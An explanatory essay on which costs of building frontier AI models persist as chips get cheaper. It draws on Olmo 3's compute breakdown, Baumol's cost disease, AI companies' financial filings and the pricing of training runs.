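# Costs of frontier AI development that do not fall with cheaper hardware

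## Which costs there are, and what it means for one not to fall

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability available at the time, so the standard moves every year. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build such models. They need specialised chips, electricity, data and skilled staff, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by over 100 independent experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Each generation of chips lowers that cost by doing more computation per dollar (hardware price-performance), and better methods lower it by reaching a given capability with less computation (algorithmic efficiency). Spending has risen anyway. According to *The finances of AI*, a tracker maintained by the research group Epoch AI, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute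 (computing capacity) and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

Part of that money goes to persistent costs, which are costs of building a capable model that do not fall, or fall much more slowly, when hardware gets cheaper. Identifying them requires knowing what a developer buys.

### How developers make a model

The leading companies publish little about their methods, so a smaller, open project is a better guide. In *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, released every stage, dataset and intermediate version of a family of language models. The models have 7 and 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and are much smaller than frontier models, but they went through the stages that *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) describes as normal for a state-of-the-art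 model today.

The first cost is research, in which staff train many models, mostly small ones, to compare designs, data mixtures and settings before they commit to a large run. Morrison and colleagues counted 8.34 million GPU-hours for Olmo 3, where a GPU-hour is one graphics chip running for one hour. Experiments and failed runs took 82% of them, and the final training runs that produced the released versions took the other 18%.

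Other staff collect and clean the training data. They filter out harmful text, remove duplicates, and balance topics and languages. The cost is largely wages, plus licence fees for text that belongs to somebody else.

The next stage is pretraining, in which the model learns patterns from an enormous body of text. At the frontier, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The pretraining run for the larger Olmo model took about 1.05 million GPU-hours. Developers spend almost all their money at this stage on chip time and the power to run the chips.

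The result can continue a text but is a poor assistant, and post-training turns it into a useful one. Developers show the model examples of good answers, then pairs of answers with the better one marked. In the reinforcement learning that follows, the model attempts tasks that are scored automatically, and training makes the kinds of attempt that scored well more likely. Producing the attempts is the expensive part. For the larger Olmo reasoning model, they averaged over 10,000 tokens (fragments of words) each, and producing them used 87% of the energy in that model's own post-training. The chips that updated the model stood idle about three quarters of the time, waiting for attempts. The developer therefore pays for chips to produce the attempts, as well as for people to write the tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* classes post-training as highly labour-intensive.

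Developers alternate between training and testing the model until it meets their specification. Before release, engineers add a chat interface, filters and tools. Specialists also look for dangerous abilities, and lawyers have to clear the launch. After release, the company monitors and updates the model. Serving customers also takes a great many chips, but that is a cost of selling a model rather than building one.

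### Price times quantity

Each of these purchases has a price and a quantity, and the cost of a model is the sum over all of them:

*C* = *p*₁*q*₁ + *p*₂*q*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*q*ₙ

Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, calculated sums of this form for four models, including OpenAI's GPT-4. Computing cost was the price per chip-hour times the number of chip-hours. Energy cost was the electricity rate times the power drawn by the chips and their cooling, times the hours. Staff cost was the number of contributors times the share of working time each gave, times yearly pay, times the length of the project.

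The price of a chip-hour can be based on what the chips cost to buy, the value they lose during the run, or the rent for equivalent chips. For GPT-4, Cottier and colleagues put the purchase at $800 million and the lost value plus energy at $40 million. The run used up the $40 million, but a newcomer without chips has to raise something like the $800 million.

Rents also move with demand, regardless of chip performance. *The Great GPU Shortage*, by the industry research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that the price of a one-year contract for Nvidia's H100 chip rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Olmo 3 used H100s, and its GPU-hours would have cost about $14 million at the October price and about $20 million at the March price. By late November 2026, servers were going unsold and rents were falling, according to The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold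 Servers, Falling Rental Rates*.

The longer trend is clearer. Epoch AI divided the computing performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter by what buyers spent on them. From the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, the average dollar bought about 49% more performance each year (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%), doubling every 1.7 years. Epoch's dashboard still gave that rate in November 2026. Performance per dollar grew only about 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly 100% a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

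The figure also makes the compute bill look somewhat better than it is. It assumes chips run at their theoretical peak speed and counts only the price of the chip, leaving out the rest of the server and the building. Epoch AI estimates that servers account for 60% of the total cost of ownership of a one-gigawatt data centre. The other 40% gets cheaper per unit of computation mainly to the extent that new chips do the same work with less power.

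### Why some costs stay

Wages are the clearest persistent cost. AI developers compete with other employers for engineers, chemists who write test questions and lawyers who read data licences. A chip that is 49% better value does not lower what these people charge. Cheaper computing could even raise wages if it leads more companies to compete for the same few researchers.

Spending on experiments persists for a different reason. Each chip generation lowers the price of an experiment, but developers run more of them. If the price of a GPU-hour falls by a third and a developer uses 50% more GPU-hours, the bill stays the same. Morrison and colleagues found that development took about half of all compute in their earlier study of models with a simpler training process, and 82% for Olmo 3. They attribute the increase to the added stages, each of which has its own settings and data choices to test.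 The Olmo 3 process had at least six main cycles of experiments, compared with one for pretraining alone.

Other costs depend on how long a project takes. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts the time to build a gigawatt-scale data centre at about two years, and better chips do not speed up construction. The developer still has to pay staff while they wait. If a project spends $40 million a year on salaries and similar bills, a three-month delay costs it $10 million, not counting lost sales.

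### Fixed and moving targets

The effect of cheaper hardware depends on what the developer is trying to reach. The fixed-target cost is the cost of reaching one unchanging level of capability, whatever the leaders have reached since. A fixed target does not require more experiments each year, so cheaper chips save the developer money. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), a paper on whether states can build their own advanced AI, states, "Capability at a fixed level becomes cheap quickly." *The Price of Progress* (Thompson, 2025) reports that the price of a given level of performance on standard tests has been falling by a factor of five to ten a year. But that is the price of running a finished model, and it reflects competition between sellers as well as better chips and methods, so it supports the claim about building costs only indirectly.

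The cost of keeping up with the leading developers rises even as chips get cheaper. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Because a dollar buys 1.49 times as much computation each year, five times the computation should cost about 3.4 times as much (5 ÷ 1.49), which is close to Epoch's own figure of 3.5 for the yearly growth in training costs.

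The effect of a delay also depends on the developer's target. A developer with a fixed target who loses three months pays idle salaries but then buys chips that are, on trend, 10% better value. If the developer is chasing the frontier, the leaders' training runs are about 50% larger by the end of those three months. *Sovereign by necessity* adds the accumulated know-how of the leading laboratories, "which money alone does not buy". This is hard to include in a sum of prices and quantities, and one can only estimate its cost indirectly, from the pay of people who have it or the time others take to learn it.

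### A worked example, and Baumol's cost disease

Suppose a project costs $100 million, of which $60 million goes to compute and $40 million to everything else, such as staff, expert data work and legal fees. The project is repeated each year with the same quantity of each input. Suppose also that hardware price-performance improves by a factor of 1.4 each year, a little below Epoch's central estimate, and that the whole compute bill falls in proportion.

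| Year | Compute ($m) | Other items ($m) | Total ($m) | Other items' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 100 | 40% |
| 1 | 43 | 40 | 83 | 48% |
| 2 | 31 | 40 | 71 | 57% |
| 3 | 22 | 40 | 62 | 65% |
| 4 | 16 | 40 | 56 | 72% |
| 5 | 11 | 40 | 51 | 78% |

After five years, the compute costs about $11 million and the total has halved. The other items still cost $40 million, but their share of the total has risen from 40% to 78%. At Epoch's rate of 1.49x a year, the compute would cost $8 million and the other items would make up 83% of the total. However much chips improve, the total never falls below $40 million.

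This all depends on holding the quantities fixed. If the project instead increased its computation fivefold every year, as frontier training does, its compute bill in year five would be about $35 billion, and the original $40 million would be negligible by comparison. That $40 million would also grow, since a project of that size needs more people. Whether persistent costs dominate a budget therefore depends on the project's target.

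The pattern in the table is an example of Baumol's cost disease. *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (Baumol, 1967) divides the economy into activities where output per hour of work keeps rising, such as manufacturing, and activities where it can hardly rise. Its extreme example is a half-hour horn quintet, which takes five players a total of two and a half hours of labour no matter how far technology advances.

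In Baumol's model, an hour of work always produces *a* units in the stagnant sector and *b*e^(*rt*) units in the progressive one, where *r* is the yearly rate of improvement and *t* is the time in years. Wages are the same in both sectors because workers can move between them, and Baumol let wages rise at the rate *r* from a starting level *W*. A unit from the progressive sector then always costs *W*/*b*, because higher pay and higher output cancel out, while a unit from the stagnant sector costs *W*e^(*rt*)/*a*, which grows without limit. The ratio between the two costs grows at the rate *r* even if wages do not rise.

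The table includes the rising ratio but not rising wages, so it understates how much the other items' share of the total grows. If those items rise by 4% a year, they reach $49 million in year five, or 81% of a $60 million total.

Baumol later applied the argument to computing itself. *Information Technology and the Service Sector* cites estimates that software production and other "handicraft" work rose from perhaps 20% of computing budgets to some 80% over the 1970s, as hardware prices collapsed. This shift was larger than the one in the table and had the same cause. The estimates are loose, as he acknowledged.

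He also qualified the argument. In 1967 he wrote that the difference between the two sectors was "a matter of degree", and in the later essay he pointed out that nearly every input has a substitute, so buyers use less of whatever becomes relatively expensive. An AI developer can do this too, by running a hundred cheap experiments instead of paying a researcher to think harder about which ten to run.

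For that reason, the claim that a cost is "irreducible" has to be tested for each item. Baumol included certain types of research and the production of computer software among the activities whose labour he thought might be "very nearly irreducible", but AI systems now write working software from a short request. The test for each item is who sets its price, whether something cheaper can do the same job, and whether its quantity grows because the target demands it or because the developer can afford more.

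Training data shows how a cost that does not fall with cheaper hardware can become one that does. Human contractors who write answers are paid by the hour. But developers increasingly use synthetic data, which models generate, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that this is making post-training less labour-intensive. The Olmo team used about 4.9 million GPU-hours to generate such data and to filter out tasks that the model already solved too often to learn from. (Those hours were on a different, slower chip and are not included in the 8.34 million.) This work gets cheaper as chips do, though salaried researchers still choose what to generate.

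## Reading the labs' accounts

Outsiders seldom know how many chip-hours went into a frontier model, what the developer paid for them or how many people worked on it. There are two ways round this. Researchers can rebuild the bill for a single model from public evidence. They can also take a company's accounts, which give dollar totals for everything the company did in a period, and split the totals into R&D compute, compute for serving customers, staff and other costs. (R&D compute is all computing for research and development, including final training runs, experiments, synthetic data and models the company never releases.)

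### Rebuilding the bill for one model

In 2024, Cottier and colleagues broke down the development costs of OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-4, Meta's OPT-175B and Google's Gemini Ultra, counting experiments as well as final training runs. Computing hardware made up 47–64% of the cost, research staff 29–49% and energy 2–6%. These are shares of a total that excludes data, lawyers, offices and operations staff.

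The staff share depends heavily on equity (pay in company shares). Cottier and colleagues had no payrolls, so they used two public databases of pay in the technology industry. They assumed a base salary of $140,000 to $160,000, added 25–40% for taxes and benefits, and allowed for equity of $35,000 to $490,000 a year. Median pay came to $330,000, which implies about $130,000 of equity. Without equity, the staff share drops to 19–33% and the hardware share rises to 61–76%. They warned that their pay estimates might be especially unreliable for young companies, such as OpenAI in its early years, because the value of the shares is uncertain.

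The hardware share also depends on how the chips are priced. Cottier and colleagues based each model's hardware cost on the value its chips lost while they were used for it, at about 28% a year. When they priced the final training runs of a larger set of models at cloud rental rates, the costs were about twice as high on average. If compute and energy for the four models had also cost twice as much, staff would have made up only 17–32% of the total, even with equity included. The difference matters when reading a company's accounts, because a company that rents its chips records the rent rather than the chips' loss in value.

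### Turning accounts into a table

An income statement starts with revenue, subtracts the costs of running the business and arrives at an operating profit or loss. A news report that gives only the revenue and the loss therefore also gives the total:

*operating costs* = *revenue* + *operating loss*

The cost of serving customers often follows from the gross margin, which is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of what the company sold:

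*cost of serving* = *revenue* × (1 − *gross margin*)

Epoch AI used both formulas for Anthropic's 2025 costs. The Information reported in December 2025 that Anthropic projected a loss of $5.2 billion on revenue of $4.5 billion, which puts costs at $9.7 billion. The reported gross margin was 40%, so serving customers cost the other 60% of revenue, or $2.7 billion. The Information also reported $4.1 billion in costs for training models, and Epoch treated all of it as R&D compute. The remaining $2.9 billion covers staff and everything else, and the reporting offered no way to separate them.

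Epoch had better data for MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers. Both had to publish detailed accounts before going public in January 2026, so Epoch could take their staff costs from those accounts. The table gives costs in millions of dollars, with each item's share of the total.

| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R&D compute | 4,100 (42%) | 142 (45%) | 183 (59%) |
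| Serving customers | 2,700 (28%) | 38 (12%) | 9 (3%) |
| Staff | 2,900 (30%), with other costs | 48 (15%) | 72 (23%) |
| Other | counted under staff | 86 (27%) | 48 (15%) |
| Total costs | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |
| Revenue | 4,500 | 53 | 27 |

Much of the difference between the columns comes from how many customers each company served. Excluding serving costs, R&D compute is 59% of costs at Anthropic, 51% at MiniMax and 60% at Z.ai. These shares are close even though Anthropic was spending on R&D compute at more than 20 times MiniMax's rate and 11 times Z.ai's.

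On these figures, 40–49% of each company's costs other than serving went on things that better chips do not make cheaper. The share for building a model alone would be lower, because these figures include salespeople, advertising and head-office expenses.

The 2024 estimates can also be checked against the two Chinese companies. Staff made up 25% of combined spending on staff and R&D compute at MiniMax and 28% at Z.ai. Epoch counted share pay, so the comparable estimate from Cottier and colleagues is 29–49%. Both companies fall below that range but within the 17–32% that results from pricing compute at rental rates. The match is rough because the companies' staff costs may include people other than researchers.

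### Anthropic's prospectus

Much better evidence on a leading developer came on 26 October 2026 with Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus a company files before selling shares to the American public. Anthropic had revenue of $16.286 billion and an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Its operating costs were therefore $16.979 billion. Compute and infrastructure took $8.945 billion, or 53%, leaving $8.034 billion for everything else.

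Most of the compute went to R&D. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, puts the share used to serve customers at less than a third. That is under $3.0 billion, so at least $6.0 billion went to R&D and any computing that fits neither category. Excluding the cost of serving customers, compute made up between 43% and 53% of costs.

Share-based pay accounts for part of the other $8.034 billion. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) gives an adjusted operating income of $1.62 billion for the same half-year, after adding back share-based pay and some other non-cash costs. That is about $2.3 billion above the $693 million loss, so share-based pay was at most 14% of operating costs.

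Anthropic amended the prospectus a week later to include the third quarter. Revenue rose to $16.956 billion, and the company went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million, Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Compute and infrastructure cost $9.863 billion, according to the research firm Sacra.

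The next table shows these periods alongside two versions of the 2025 accounts, in billions of dollars. One version is the reporting that Epoch used. The other comes from a draft prospectus that Reuters described in *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026).

| Period | Revenue | Operating costs | Compute | Everything else | Everything else, share of costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
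| 2025, press reports of December 2025 | 4.5 | 9.7 | 6.8 | 2.9 | 30% |
| 2025, draft prospectus | 4.6 | 12.7 | 7.3 | 5.3 | 42% |
| January–June 2026 | 16.3 | 17.0 | 8.9 | 8.0 | 47% |
| July–September 2026 | 17.0 | 17.5 | 9.9 | 7.7 | 44% |

The last line includes a $2.0 billion charge unrelated to building models. Anthropic matches its employees' charitable donations and recorded the cost as an operating expense, though it paid no cash for it in the quarter. Without the charge, everything else was $5.7 billion, or 36% of costs.

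The first-half totals can also be split into quarters. Anthropic's second-quarter revenue was $11.555 billion and its profit was $974 million, so its costs were $10.6 billion. Tully reports that revenue was 2.08 times compute spending that quarter, so compute cost about $5.6 billion. Subtracting the second-quarter figures from the half-year totals leaves about $3.4 billion of compute and $3.0 billion of other costs for the first quarter. Between the first and third quarters, compute spending nearly tripled and other costs, excluding the donations, nearly doubled. Cheaper hardware does not lower those other costs, but they are far from fixed. A company growing this fast hires people and sells more, and the prospectus figures do not show how much of the increase was necessary to build the models.

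The compute line also combines price and quantity. Anthropic blamed its third-quarter loss mainly on the donation charge and on $5.0 billion of compute rented under short-term commitments, which "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year contracts. These short-term rentals were about half of the quarter's compute bill. If they cost 13% more than long-term capacity would have, the premium was as large as the operating loss. Part of the rise in spending since the spring therefore came from higher prices rather than more computation, and dividing the bill by a standard price per chip-hour will overestimate how much computing Anthropic did.

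### OpenAI and xAI

OpenAI filed for a listing confidentially in June 2026, according to Reuters, so evidence on its costs is fragmentary. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a post in a financial newsletter, describes an OpenAI statement showing costs of $34 billion, close to half of which went to Microsoft. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Companies Data Hub* cites a forecast that OpenAI's cloud bill for 2025 would exceed $15 billion, around three times the 2024 figure. If the statement covers 2025, the two figures are consistent, and compute would have been at least 44% of OpenAI's costs, compared with 58% at Anthropic in the draft prospectus.

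OpenAI has committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*, while Anthropic spent $18.8 billion in the first nine months of the year. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts growth in compute spending at 3x a year for OpenAI and 4x for Anthropic. None of these OpenAI figures separates R&D compute from serving, so they can supply the total in a cost table but few of the individual entries.

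xAI, the developer of the Grok models, presents a different problem, because it belongs to SpaceX. SpaceX's accounts combine an AI developer with a rocket business, and the group also rents out data centres. One of its customers is Anthropic. inter.capital's *Meet the father of Claude*, an article on an investment site, cites SpaceX's prospectus of May 2026 for a contract under which Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month to use the Colossus data centres.

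At that full rate, the contract comes to $3.75 billion a quarter, or 38% of Anthropic's compute bill for the third quarter. SpaceX records the cost of owning and running the chips, and Anthropic records rent for the same chips, so adding the two counts them twice. An estimate of xAI's spending has to exclude both SpaceX's rocket costs and the cost of the capacity that Anthropic rents.

Google's and Meta's accounts are also hard to interpret. Epoch estimates that Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had computing power equal to between 1 million and 2.5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips at the end of 2025. The range is wide because Epoch does not know how Google divides its chips between the laboratory, cloud customers and its other AI products.

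### Leaked and filed numbers

December press reports on Anthropic's 2025 accounts were close to the draft prospectus on revenue and only 7% low on compute. But they put all other costs at $2.9 billion, whereas the prospectus implies $5.3 billion, so they missed almost half of the costs that cheaper chips do not reduce.

The most likely reason is that The Information reported an EBITDA loss, which leaves out interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation (the gradual writing-off of things the company has bought). Companies often leave share pay out of such figures too. Epoch meant to include share pay in its comparison but had only the reported loss to work from. It called its Anthropic estimates "somewhat speculative" because it was unsure of the underlying accounting. The December figures were also projections, made before the year ended.

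The correction changes the comparison with MiniMax and Z.ai. If serving customers did cost $2.7 billion in 2025 and all the additional compute in the draft was for R&D, R&D compute falls from 59% to 47% of Anthropic's costs other than serving, a lower share than at either Chinese company.

Some leaks are accurate but cover only part of the business. *This Is How Much Anthropic and Cursor Spend On Amazon Web Services*, from the technology newsletter Where's Your Ed At, reported that Anthropic spent $2.66 billion on Amazon's cloud service from January to September 2025. Sacra gives $4.381 billion for all compute and infrastructure in those months. The Amazon bill was therefore about 61% of the total and left out $1.7 billion of spending.

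Leaks that come just before a filing can still be wrong about profit. In October 2026 the press put Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion (Williams 2026, *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*), within 1% of the filed figure. But the reported adjusted operating margin was 11% (Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*), while the amended prospectus gave 15%, a difference of about $0.7 billion on revenue of $17 billion.

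A filing is better evidence than a leak, but some parts of it are more reliable than others. An American prospectus must include audited annual accounts, while the figures for the most recent months do not have to be audited. Rijo points out that Anthropic's statements for the nine months to September 2026 are unaudited.

### Share pay and cash

Whether to count share pay depends on the purpose of the estimate. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports adjusted operating margins of 19% for the second quarter and 15% for the third, excluding share pay and charitable charges. Those margins imply that share pay and any smaller charitable gifts came to about $1.2 billion in the second quarter and $1.1 billion in the third. Anthropic can report a profit or a loss for the same quarter depending on whether it counts these costs.

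Paying staff in shares uses no cash, which is one reason Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion of cash over the first nine months of 2026, by Sacra's figures, despite an operating loss. An estimate of how much money a developer must raise can therefore leave out share pay, but an estimate of staff costs has to include it, because existing owners end up with a smaller part of the company. A government laboratory or a charity has no shares to offer, so it would need to pay the full amount in cash or hire people who will accept less.

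Cash spending also differs from recorded costs when a company buys its chips. Anthropic's capital spending in the first half of 2026 was only $482 million, according to Tully, because it rented almost all its computing, and a company records rent as it uses the capacity. Anthropic has now begun to plan data centres for which it buys the chips itself. A buyer pays at the start but records the expense over several years, so in the early years its income statement will show a smaller compute cost than the cash it has paid.

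### Payments to cloud partners

Two AI developers with identical operations can report different compute shares of total cost, depending on how they record sales made through cloud companies. Developers sell some of their models through the cloud companies that also supply their chips, and the cloud company keeps part of the price. Suppose a developer has costs of $5.0 billion, of which $3.0 billion is compute, and a cloud company sells $2.0 billion of access to its models and keeps $0.5 billion. If the developer records the whole $2.0 billion as revenue, it has to record the cloud company's $0.5 billion as a cost, so its total costs are $5.5 billion and compute is 55% of them. If it records only the $1.5 billion it receives, its costs stay at $5.0 billion and compute is 60%. Its profit is the same either way.

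OpenAI's payments to Microsoft have included a share of OpenAI's revenue as well as rent for computing. In the statement that Cape Fear Advisors describes, about 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue went to Microsoft. Putting all of that 81% in the row for serving customers would overstate the row by whatever part was revenue share. Microsoft is also an investor in OpenAI, so the rent may not be what an unconnected customer would pay.

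### Unlike periods

In Epoch's table, MiniMax's total of $314 million covers nine months, while Z.ai's total of $312 million covers six. Z.ai was therefore spending about $52 million a month to MiniMax's $35 million, and nearly twice as much on R&D compute ($30.5 million a month against $15.8 million). Shares of the total can be compared across unequal periods, but amounts have to be converted to monthly or yearly rates first.

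Scaling part-year figures to a full year is unreliable for a company that grows as fast as Anthropic. Its revenue was $4.7 billion for January to March 2026 and $11.6 billion for April to June, according to Williams. Doubling its first-half compute bill gives $17.9 billion for the year, scaling up the first nine months gives $25.1 billion, and multiplying the third quarter by four gives $39.5 billion. Anthropic had already spent $18.8 billion on compute by the end of September, more than the first method predicts for all of 2026. The $39.5 billion figure is right for the current rate of spending but not for the cost of models that Anthropic trained in the spring.

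### The $80.7 billion loss

Anthropic's net loss for the first half of 2026 was $80.748 billion, more than a hundred times its operating loss. EconoTimes reports that $72.388 billion of the net loss came from revaluing financing instruments, including convertible notes, and the rest of the difference between the two losses also came from outside operating costs.

A convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares. Suppose an investor lends $100 in return for a note that converts into ten shares, each worth $10 at the time. If the shares rise to $25, the right to receive ten of them is worth $250. If the company records the note at its current value, its debt to the investor goes up by $150. The accounts show that increase as an expense, which adds to the company's reported loss even though it has paid out no money.

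The investor records a gain instead of a charge. Cape Fear Advisors cites a $12.3 billion gain that Amazon reported in one quarter, mainly on its preferred stock in Anthropic. Like Anthropic's, OpenAI's statement shows large charges between the operating loss and the net loss, roughly $40 billion in its case. AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports that Anthropic's charges continued in the third quarter and brought its nine-month net loss to $104 billion, including $94 billion for the accounting adjustment.

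None of this belongs in a cost table. Adding Anthropic's first-half net loss to its revenue would give costs of $97 billion, nearly six times the $17 billion it cost to run the company.

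## Pricing the final training run

Company accounts combine every model and experiment, but anyone who knows how much arithmetic a final training run took can price it separately. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a chip. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use this formula:

*cost* = *FLOP* ÷ (*peak chip speed* × *utilisation* × 3,600) × *price of a chip-hour*

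Peak speed is the number of operations a chip can do per second under ideal conditions. Utilisation is the fraction of that speed the run achieves, which is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other. The factor of 3,600 converts seconds into hours.

A language model's FLOP count depends mainly on the model's size and how much text it is trained on. As a rule of thumb, pretraining takes six operations for each parameter in use, per token of text. A model that uses 100 billion parameters and is trained on 17 trillion tokens therefore needs about 10²⁵ FLOP.

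Suppose the developer trains the model on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 with the same peak speed but slower connections. The H800 can do 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. At 25% utilisation, it does 2.47 × 10¹⁴ a second, or 8.9 × 10¹⁷ an hour. A run of 10²⁵ operations therefore takes about 11.2 million chip-hours, which is 47 days on 10,000 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, it costs about $22 million.

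Denain and Wu assumed utilisation of 15–35% for pretraining and prices of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. The table gives the cost of the same 10²⁵ FLOP across those ranges, in millions of dollars.

| Utilisation | $1.50 an hour | $2.00 an hour | $3.00 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 28 | 37 | 56 |
| 25% | 17 | 22 | 34 |
| 35% | 12 | 16 | 24 |

The highest figure is almost five times the lowest, so a single estimate is of little use unless it comes with these two assumptions.

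Reinforcement learning widens the range, because chips run well below their peak speed while generating the model's attempts at tasks. Denain and Wu assume 5–20% utilisation for this stage in their main text and 1–10% in their appendix. At 10% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour, 10²⁵ FLOP would cost $56 million. Pricing a run therefore requires knowing how its FLOP are split between pretraining and reinforcement learning.

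The cost also depends on the number format, because chips work faster on 8-bit numbers than on the more precise 16-bit ones. Denain and Wu use a peak of 1.513 × 10¹⁵ operations per second for models whose developers say they used the 8-bit format. That peak would cut the $22 million estimate to about $15 million at the same utilisation.

The FLOP count is sometimes the least certain input to a cost estimate. MiniMax did not publish enough about its video model Hailuo 02 for a precise count, so Denain and Wu estimate that training it cost between $5 million and $51 million.

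### Owning and renting chips

A developer that owns its chips pays no hourly price, so analysts have to derive one from the purchase price. Cottier and colleagues multiplied the price of a chip by 1.64 to cover the rest of the server, then by 1.23 to cover the network between servers. A hypothetical $20,000 chip would cost about $40,000 installed.

They then charged each run for its chips' loss in value:

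*hardware cost per chip-hour* = *value at the start of the run* × 0.32 ÷ 8,760

A year has 8,760 hours. The 0.32 is the yearly rate of loss at the start of the run, and the loss over a full year is 28% because the rate applies to a shrinking value.

The $40,000 chip costs $1.48 an hour when new, $1.07 after a year and $0.78 after two. With another 10 cents an hour for electricity, the 11.2 million chip-hours cost about $18 million on new chips, $13 million on year-old chips and $10 million on two-year-old chips. Renting at $2 an hour costs about $22 million.

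Cottier and colleagues' cost estimates roughly doubled when they used cloud rental prices. They expected those prices to overstate what the largest developers pay, because those companies own their chips or negotiate private deals. A cloud company's price also has to cover its buildings, staff, interest payments, idle chips and profit.

An owner also bears some of those costs. The ownership method leaves out interest, data-centre staff and the building, and it counts hardware only for the hours a run uses. If the chips sit idle a fifth of the time, the hardware cost of a run is 25% higher. The true cost to an owner is therefore probably between the two estimates.

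The gap can also be much wider than a factor of two. Nvidia released the H100 in September 2022, so by March 2026 the ownership method would have written off about two thirds of the chip's value. The hourly charge for a chip that cost $40,000 installed would be $0.48, plus electricity. A one-year H100 contract cost $2.35 an hour that month. A developer that trained on its own H100s gave up the chance to rent them out at that price, which the ownership method leaves out.

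The ownership method suits estimates of what a training run costs a company that already has chips, while rental prices suit estimates for a newcomer that would have to rent them. Cottier and colleagues recommend the ownership method for frontier models where the data allow.

### DeepSeek-V3's $5.576 million

The best-known price for a training run comes from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts the cost at $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million H800 GPU-hours at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. Pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens took 2.664 million of those hours, extending the length of text the model can handle took 119,000, and post-training took 5,000.

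DeepSeek's GPU-hour total is plausible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimates from the model's design that training required 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about 2.5 million GPU-hours, 10% below that total. If that FLOP count is spread over the pretraining hours, the chips ran at 31% of their 16-bit peak speed, within Denain and Wu's range. The same paper prices the run at only $2.9 million, mostly because it assumes a chip-hour costs about $1.16 instead of $2.

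DeepSeek trained the model on its own cluster of 2,048 chips, so the $5.576 million is also not what it paid. At the illustrative ownership rates above, the hours would cost $3.3 million to $4.4 million. Buying the cluster at $40,000 per chip would cost $82 million.

The largest omission is research. The technical report states that its total covers only the official training run and leaves out "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". (In an ablation experiment, researchers train a model without one feature to see how much it contributes.) The total also excludes salaries. A developer that already had DeepSeek's data, code and settings could repeat the run for about $6 million in rent, but that figure does not show how much it cost to work out those settings.

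The Allen Institute considered training time more representative than a single dollar figure, so it reported that its larger Olmo 3 reasoning model took about 56 days on 1,024 H100s from the start of training to evaluation. *Olmo 3* puts the cost at $2.75 million, at $2 per GPU-hour. At the same price, the 8.34 million GPU-hours that Morrison and colleagues counted for the whole Olmo 3 family would cost $16.7 million, about six times as much.

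### How fast methods improve

Better methods lower the cost of reaching a given capability faster than better chips do, but the saving is harder to measure.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 test scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks (standard tests) into one capability scale. GPT-4 scores 1.60 on it and GPT-5 scores 2.65. They then assumed that a model's capability depends on its training compute and the quality of its methods:

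*capability* = *k* × ln(*FLOP*) + *b*

Here *k* measures how much capability extra compute adds, and *b* measures the quality of the methods. The two are hard to separate because newer models usually have both more compute and better methods. Ho and colleagues therefore estimated *k* from three generations of Meta's Llama models. Each generation has four models of different sizes. Meta trained these four with the same methods and data, so differences in their capability should come from compute.

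In the equation capability = *k* × ln(FLOP) + *b*, the average *k* was 0.168, and *b* rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. At constant capability, ln(FLOP) therefore falls by 0.297 ÷ 0.168 = 1.77 a year, which means the compute needed falls about sixfold (e^1.77 ≈ 6).

The sixfold figure is very uncertain. The first Llama generation alone gives a rate of 5x a year, the second gives 4x and Llama 3.1 gives 20x, with confidence intervals that run from 1x to 50x. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it. They also assumed that methods improve at the same rate for large and small runs, because they had too little data to check.

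Other estimates are lower. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a study of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, which found that the pretraining compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, a 2.7x reduction per year. It also cites an estimate based on the prices of running open models, which gives 3.2x a year after removing the effect of better hardware. The 2.7x figure covers only pretraining, and its data end before developers began to scale up reinforcement learning, which probably explains part of the difference.

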